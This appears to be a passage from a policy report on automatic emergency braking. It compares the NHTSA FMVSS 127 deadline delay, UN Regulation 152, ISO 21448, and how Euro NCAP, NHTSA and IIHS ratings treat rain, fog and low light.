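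NHTSA published that proposal on 24 November 2026. It would move the deadline for large manufacturers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and the deadline for small ones from 2030 to 2032. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA issues a final rule, although NHTSA wrote in the headline of its press release that the department "extends" the mandate. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

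The agency's main reason is that model year 2025 cars struggled in preliminary tests at high speed and in low light. It is also asking for data on whether the standard is practicable and on the dangers of unexpected braking. Those questions reopen the dispute over the no-contact rule, so the agency could change the requirements as well as the date.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of safety groups and insurers, opposes the delay. In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, its president, Chase (2026), calls the delay unnecessary and argues that the industry should be able to comply by 2029, since 90 per cent of new cars already have some form of AEB. Chase also finds the delay hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the introduction of driverless cars, which also brake automatically.

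The 90 per cent figure only weakly supports that argument, because a car can have AEB and still fall far short of FMVSS 127. NHTSA's tests of 2023 cars and the rapid improvement in the IIHS results support it better. If NHTSA's estimate of 362 lives saved a year is right, and no car built during the two extra years met the standard voluntarily, the delay would lead to roughly 720 more deaths over the time those cars are on the road. The true number should be lower, because some cars will meet the standard early.

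### UN Regulation 152 and the European Union

UN Regulation 152 covers AEB on cars and light vans. The countries that apply it, including EU members, the United Kingdom and Japan, accept one another's approvals. The EU's General Safety Regulation has required every new car to have AEB that responds to vehicles since July 2024, and to pedestrians and cyclists as well since July 2026. The American deadline for pedestrian AEB is almost three years away.

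Regulation 152 demands less than NHTSA does. According to carmakers' comments to NHTSA, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 40 km/h, while from 42 to 60 km/h the regulation sets a maximum impact speed for each approach speed. A car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 60 km/h may still hit it at up to 35 km/h. The requirements for pedestrians are more lenient still. The regulation also allows a failed test run to be repeated, which NHTSA refused to permit.

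These figures apply on a flat, dry road in daylight, without sunlight blinding the sensors. Regulation 152 allows for weaker performance in other conditions, but it forbids the system to deactivate or unreasonably change its control strategy in them. A maker that switched AEB off in the rain would therefore have difficulty getting approval under Regulation 152, whereas FMVSS 127 appears to permit switching it off.

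The test body checks compliance with this clause mainly through documents. The maker must describe how the system works, what its limits are and how it stays safe when something goes wrong. The test body reviews these documents and can run its own checks on the car, but the regulation specifies neither an amount of rain nor a speed reduction the car must achieve in it. A camera-only car that keeps AEB on in heavy rain but misses most pedestrians can still comply. The clause's effect depends on how closely the test body questions the maker.

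Regulation 152 handles unwanted braking similarly. The maker must show that it has designed the system to avoid braking when a driver would see no danger, and the review must cover a short list of traffic situations. The regulation also requires a warning when AEB fails but, as Nissan pointed out in its comments to NHTSA, does not specify the warning light's form.

### China's move to a mandatory standard

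China's 2021 standard for AEB on passenger cars, GB/T 39901, is voluntary. In 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft mandatory replacement that also covers light commercial vehicles.

### What ISO 21448 asks about rain

ISO 21448 comes closest to directly requiring makers to examine how rain affects a camera. It uses the term "triggering condition" for an event or circumstance that makes a function dangerous even though no part has failed. Heavy rain that makes a camera-only AEB system miss a pedestrian would be an example.

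Once the maker has identified heavy rain as a triggering condition, it must judge how often such rain will occur and how much harm could follow. If the risk is too high, the maker must change the design, for example by adding radar, or limit the function and inform the driver. It then has to test the known situations and look for unknown ones, such as an unforeseen combination of spray and brake lights. After the car goes on sale, the maker should watch for new problems.

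ISO 21448 does not specify what share of pedestrians AEB must detect in rain or the lowest visibility in which it must work. The maker decides what risk is acceptable and has to justify the decision, so two makers could both follow the standard and sell cars that perform very differently in the same storm.

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, and FMVSS 127 does not. As an alternative to the track tests, NHTSA considered requiring makers to keep records showing they had followed ISO 21448 or similar standards to limit unwanted braking. ZF and Volkswagen supported the idea. Fiat Chrysler objected that a safety standard should apply to the finished car, not to how the maker developed it, and Mitsubishi said nobody can predict every false alarm.

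NHTSA kept the track tests and dropped the record-keeping requirement, although it said that following such standards in good faith probably makes cars safer. The agency can still demand the records when it questions a maker's certification or investigates a defect. If the maker had identified rain as a danger and done nothing about it, its own analysis could then be used as evidence against it.

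### Test conditions compared

| Condition | FMVSS 127 | UN Regulation 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain or snow | Not tested | Not tested |
| Fog | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wet or icy road | Not tested | Not tested |
| Low sun ahead | Not tested | Not tested |
| Darkness, vehicle ahead | Not tested | Not tested |
| Darkness, pedestrian | Tested with lower and upper beams | Not tested |
| Duty outside the test conditions | No required braking performance | AEB must not deactivate or unreasonably change its control strategy |

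*Weather and light in the track tests of each rule. FMVSS 127 does not yet bind manufacturers.*

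## What safety ratings test, and how they treat weather

Euro NCAP and the two main American rating programmes do not test automatic braking in rain, snow or fog. Euro NCAP's 2026 ratings give credit for coping with bad weather, but it is worth only about 0.75 of the 60 points for frontal collisions and is based on the manufacturer's own evidence.

### How voluntary ratings shape cars

Carmakers design for the tests because good ratings help sell cars, though no law requires them to earn five stars. When NHTSA added forward collision warning to its ratings in 2011, about 6 per cent of vehicles had a system that met the criteria. By 2023, 92 per cent did, according to NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025). For automatic braking, the share rose from under 5 per cent in 2017 to over 80 per cent of model year 2023 vehicles. A 2016 pledge by 20 manufacturers to fit AEB also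 contributed to that rise.

A rating can also lead carmakers to concentrate on the exact conditions of the test. A Euro NCAP representative told Auto Express that in any game with rules "you can find a trick to beat it", and that everyone knew the formula for five stars. This is why Euro NCAP added variations to its tests in 2026. In *Euro NCAP* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, welcomes the new ratings but says that voluntary ratings cannot replace legislation.

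### Euro NCAP's pedestrian and car scenarios

Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), version 1.2 of which appeared in July, gives 40 points for avoiding cars and motorcycles and 20 for avoiding pedestrians and cyclists. These are the scenarios for pedestrians and cars:

| Scenario | Speed of the car | Light | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult walks across from the near side | 10–60 km/h | Day and night | 1.25 |
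| Adult runs across from the far side | 10–60 km/h | Day and night | 1.25 |
| Child crosses from behind parked cars | 10–60 km/h | Day and night | 2.5 |
| Adult walks ahead in the same direction | 10–80 km/h | Day and night | 2.5 |
| Adult crosses as the car turns | 10–25 km/h | Day | 2.5 |
| Stationary car ahead | 10–80 km/h | Day | 1.5 |
| Slower car ahead | 30–130 km/h | Day | 3 |
| Car ahead brakes | 30–130 km/h | Day | 2 |
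| Oncoming car in the same lane | 30–100 km/h | Day | 5 |
| Car turns across an oncoming car | 10–25 km/h | Day | 5 |
| Car crosses at a junction | 20–80 km/h | Day | 7.5 |

*Pedestrian and car scenarios in Euro NCAP's frontal collision tests. Motorcycles and cyclists account for the other 26 points.*

Each scenario is a grid of test cases. For an adult crossing from the near side, Euro NCAP combines six speeds with five impact positions across the car's front, which gives 30 cases by day and 30 at night. The easier cases make up the Standard Range, which carries most of the points. The Extended Range covers harder cases, such as those where the car's corner would hit the pedestrian.

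In most scenarios, the score for each test case depends on the speed at impact. A car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 60 km/h earns full marks if it avoids contact, three-quarters for an impact at up to 10 km/h, half at up to 20 km/h, a quarter at up to 30 km/h and nothing above that. This is more lenient than the US standard, which requires no contact. In the higher-speed tests with a stationary car or an adult walking ahead, the system can earn the points by giving a timely warning instead of braking automatically.

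Night tests account for about 3.4 of the 10 pedestrian points, before any allowance for robustness. In these tests, street lamps light the track when the pedestrian crosses, but not when the pedestrian walks ahead of the car. The main tests with cars as targets take place only in daylight, even though darkness impaired the production-grade camera that Perez, Aparicio and colleagues tested.

### Predictions and random checks

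Euro NCAP has too many test cases to run them all on the track. The scenario in which the car ahead brakes has 77, up from four under the previous rules. The manufacturer therefore predicts each result before testing begins, either from simulations that follow Euro NCAP's rules or simply by declaring it. The test laboratory then checks a random selection, usually three cases from each scenario's Standard Range and two from its Extended Range.

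Euro NCAP scales the maker's predicted score according to the results of these checks. If one of three Standard Range checks fails, the car keeps 67 per cent of the predicted points for that part of the scenario. If two fail, it keeps 33 per cent if the predictions came from simulation and nothing if the maker only declared them. Euro NCAP allows a 2 km/h tolerance in impact speed. After a failure, the maker can pay for two more runs, both of which the car must pass.

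Random checks make it risky for a carmaker to exaggerate its predictions. A carmaker that overstated a tenth of its pedestrian predictions would have about a 96 per cent chance of failing at least one of the 30 Standard Range checks.

The laboratory also checks some of the robustness layers in this way. It picks one layer at random for each scenario, such as a pedestrian who walks 3 km/h faster than usual or a human driver in place of the steering robot. If the car does worse than predicted, it loses the credit for that layer in that scenario. If a layer fails in two scenarios with the same kind of road user, the car loses the credit for that layer in every scenario with that kind of road user.

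### The dossier on false positives

A maker could score well on the track by making its system brake on weak evidence. To discourage this, if a car cuts its speed by more than 35 km/h from a starting speed of 40 km/h or more, Euro NCAP requires a dossier showing that the system rarely brakes without cause in real driving. Euro NCAP may check this with scenes in which the car should not brake. Read literally, the rule covers any car that stops from 40 km/h, but it comes after the scoring bands for head-on crashes, so Euro NCAP may intend it only for those.

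Euro NCAP does not say how low the rate of unwanted braking must be. But under its *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026), testers also watch for false positives while driving the car on public roads, and Euro NCAP can withhold a star rating if drivers would find the car's behaviour unacceptable.

Carmakers can also adjust AEB to the driver's state. If the car's monitoring system finds the driver attentive, AEB may respond less strongly in the cases at the edge of the Standard Range and not at all in the Extended Range. If the driver is distracted, AEB must perform as predicted. This could reduce unwanted braking without reducing protection for distracted drivers, who need it most.

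### Weather on the test track

Euro NCAP runs its track tests on a dry surface with no visible moisture, in temperatures between 5 and 40 °C and wind below 10 metres per second. No rain or snow may be falling, and visibility must exceed 1 km. Even at 1 km visibility, an object 50 metres away keeps 86 per cent of its contrast.

Daylight tests require more than 2,000 lux, with no strong shadows across the track apart from those of the car and the target. In direct sunlight, testers may not drive towards or away from the sun. These rules make the results repeatable, but they exclude low sun and strong shadows from the tests, and both are known problems for cameras.

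### What the adverse-weather layer asks for

The 2026 protocol covers bad weather through a robustness layer called "adverse weather conditions". To claim this layer, a carmaker must show that the function remains available in rain and fog, and when dirt, ice or moisture is present. A separate layer covers low sun in the same way.

The evidence for adverse weather and low sun comes from the maker's driving data, and Euro NCAP makes no provision for testing either on a track. It may ask for a track test of some other perception layers, including darkness, headlamp glare, roadside clutter and parked cars that hide a pedestrian. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) describes the track set-ups, none of which involves rain, fog or dirt. In one, a stopped oncoming car shines its low beams from the next lane, 1.5 to 2.5 metres beyond the pedestrian's path.

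Availability is a much weaker requirement than performance. Euro NCAP counts a function as available if it can detect and classify road users. If rain cuts the distance at which a camera detects a pedestrian to 15 metres, the function is still available. But a car at 60 km/h that takes half a second to confirm the pedestrian and then brakes at 6 m/s² hits them at about 51 km/h. An impact at that speed would earn no points on the dry track.

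The layer does give makers a reason to keep AEB on in the rain. They can claim the points even if the system detects fewer pedestrians, but they cannot honestly claim them if the system switches off.

### What the field-data template requests

Makers report their evidence on a form in Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026). They list each sensor, where it sits and any measure that keeps it working, such as a heating panel. They then tick a box for each kind of road user that the system can detect in each condition, and explain how they checked this. The evidence can come from the following sources:

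- driving to collect images for training the detector
- long-term studies of a few instrumented cars
- large test campaigns with hired drivers
- data from customers' cars
- track tests

For all of these except track tests, the form has spaces for the distance driven and the shares of driving by day and night, under clear and cloudy skies, and on dry, wet and snowy roads. It has no space for rainfall, fog density or visibility. A maker could therefore report thousands of kilometres on wet roads even if much of that distance was driven after the rain had stopped.

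The form also covers three results: the share of relevant objects the system detected, how accurately it classified them, and how often AEB braked for something absent or outside the car's path. It does not separate them by weather, so good results on dry roads could hide poor ones in rain. A detection rate measured on the system's training images would also overstate its performance, because a network usually does better on those than on new images.

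Finally, for each kind of road user in each condition it claims, the maker supplies at least three video clips, each 3 to 5 seconds long, that show the system classifying the road user. The maker also declares that the system's strategy for avoiding a collision stays the same as in the track tests. This matters because a system could recognise a pedestrian in the rain and still not brake.

Three clips show that detection is possible, but not how often it succeeds. The maker chooses which clips to send, so it could supply three even if its system missed nine out of ten pedestrians in heavy rain. The detection rate would be more informative, but makers may leave fields blank if the figures are unavailable or commercially sensitive.

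Euro NCAP says it uses the form to check whether the manufacturer has made a reasonable effort to test the function in these conditions, not to compare manufacturers or hold them to set detection rates. It accepts some loss of performance if the function remains at least partly available and the manufacturer can justify the loss with evidence.

### What the layer is worth

Euro NCAP divides each scenario's robustness points equally among the layers that apply to it. The value of one layer is therefore

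layer value = robustness points for the scenario / number of applicable layers

A car can claim these points only in scenarios where it has earned at least half of the Standard Range score. For pedestrians, the adverse-weather layer is worth the following:

| Pedestrian scenario | Robustness points | Applicable layers | Adverse-weather layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crosses from the near side | 0.125 | 10 | 0.0125 |
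| Adult crosses from the far side | 0.125 | 10 | 0.0125 |
| Child crosses from behind parked cars | 0.25 | 10 | 0.0250 |
| Adult walks ahead | 0.25 | 7 | 0.0357 |
| Adult crosses as the car turns | 0.25 | 9 | 0.0278 |
| Total | 1.0 | – | 0.1135 |

*Calculated from the tables in Euro NCAP's frontal collision protocol.*

The same calculation gives 0.113 points for cyclists, 0.197 for motorcycles and 0.323 for cars. A maker that claims the layer everywhere therefore earns about 0.75 of the 60 points for frontal collisions, or 1.25 per cent. All the robustness layers together are worth 6 points. The night cases in the pedestrian tests are worth about 30 times as much as detecting pedestrians in bad weather.

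The robustness layer's credit for bad weather is too small to decide many star ratings. Frontal collisions account for 60 of the 100 points for crash avoidance, one of four areas in which a car must reach a minimum score. Five stars require 70 points for crash avoidance in 2026 and 80 from 2027. The credit could lift a car over the threshold if it would otherwise just miss, but the maker can also make up a shortfall of up to five points with surplus points from a neighbouring area. The lane-departure tests have their own robustness layers, which add a little more credit for bad weather.

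The layer also gives carmakers almost no reason to add radar. If its maker supplies the three clips of pedestrians in bad weather, a camera-only car earns the same 0.11 points as a car with radar that detects nearly every pedestrian in fog.

### Why Euro NCAP does not test in rain

*Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, explains how Euro NCAP and its partners chose the layers over three years. They wanted variations that matter in real crashes, challenge current systems and give repeatable results in every laboratory, without making the tests too long or expensive. According to the paper, physical tests cannot yet assess some perception problems reliably on a large scale, so the assessment has to rely on the maker's data for those.

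Data from public roads is more realistic because it includes natural rain, spray and dirt. Artificial rain is also uneven, as Xia and colleagues found, so two cars with equally good cameras could score differently because one drove through heavier rain.

Cost is also a constraint. If a maker claims points in every scenario, the rules require about 130 random track runs per car, and Euro NCAP assessed more than 120 vehicles in 2025. One rain run for each of the ten sets of pedestrian tests would add only about 8 per cent to the number of runs. The greater expense would be building weather halls long enough for a car to reach 60 km/h and making the rain consistent between them.

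A simpler test is still possible despite these difficulties. ADAC, which employs one of the paper's authors, has already tested new cars' braking in artificial rain and fog. AAA's car-mounted rig doesn't require a hall and could wet every windscreen in much the same way. Such a test would measure braking with water on the glass, but not the effect of spray and haze further ahead.

Palao and colleagues acknowledge that the programme is "not fully independent" for these layers because it relies on makers' evidence. They call this reliance transitional and expect robustness to count for more in later ratings. From 2029, they propose testing across a wider range of conditions, possibly including variations in light and weather, and using simulation and real-world driving as well as track tests.

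Their early research also shows why weather needs its own tests. In trials with four cars, they changed the pedestrian's clothing and posture, added cones and parked vehicles, and made the test car weave slightly. These small changes sharply reduced some cars' braking performance. Changes to the target's movement generally reduced it more than changes to what the sensors saw, but the trials included no rain or fog, so this does not show that weather matters less.

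### The American ratings

NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program gives star ratings for crash protection but only pass marks for driver assistance. When a manufacturer reports that a model passes the test for a function, NHTSA puts a tick beside that function on its website. The tests take place on a dry track in clear weather. NHTSA describes the scheme as "a consumer information program, not a compliance program", so a car that fails can still go on sale.

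In late 2024 NHTSA decided to add pedestrian AEB and make the existing AEB tests harder from model year 2026. On 25 April 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked for a delay of at least a year. It complained of unresolved technical questions and short notice, and said pass marks do not let buyers compare cars properly. NHTSA had also not yet published its procedures for testing how well a car protects a pedestrian it hits.

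NHTSA delayed the changes to model year 2027 and planned to use the extra year to check its procedures on 2025 cars. It gives credit to 2026 models that pass the new braking tests early. Pedestrian AEB has separate check marks for day and night, so buyers can see whether a camera that passes in daylight also passes in the dark.

Buyers could easily confuse these ticks with another new result. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* announces that 102 models from 10 makers met new criteria for 2027. They cover how well a car protects a pedestrian it hits, not whether it brakes in time.

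IIHS also tests on a dry track, by day and at night. According to IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026), a car needs an acceptable or good pedestrian rating for the Top Safety Pick award and a good one for the higher Top Safety Pick+. The higher award also requires an acceptable or good result in a vehicle-to-vehicle braking test that IIHS introduced in 2024. Both awards require acceptable or good headlamps on every version of the car, which help both the driver and the camera at night.

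Camera-only cars can do well under these rules. The 2026–27 Tesla Model Y earned the higher award in September 2026 with good ratings in every category. The 2026 Honda Civic does not qualify for it because its pedestrian rating is only acceptable. Neither result shows how the car would brake on a wet night.

### Japan and China

Japan's programme, JNCAP, appears to have influenced how Euro NCAP treats glare. Palao and colleagues reproduce a working draft of Euro NCAP's scenarios that includes glare at night from a vehicle in the next lane and lists JNCAP as the source. Headlamp glare is much easier to standardise than rain, because a laboratory can park a car with its lights on in the same place for every run. China's programme, C-NCAP, also rates pedestrian AEB.
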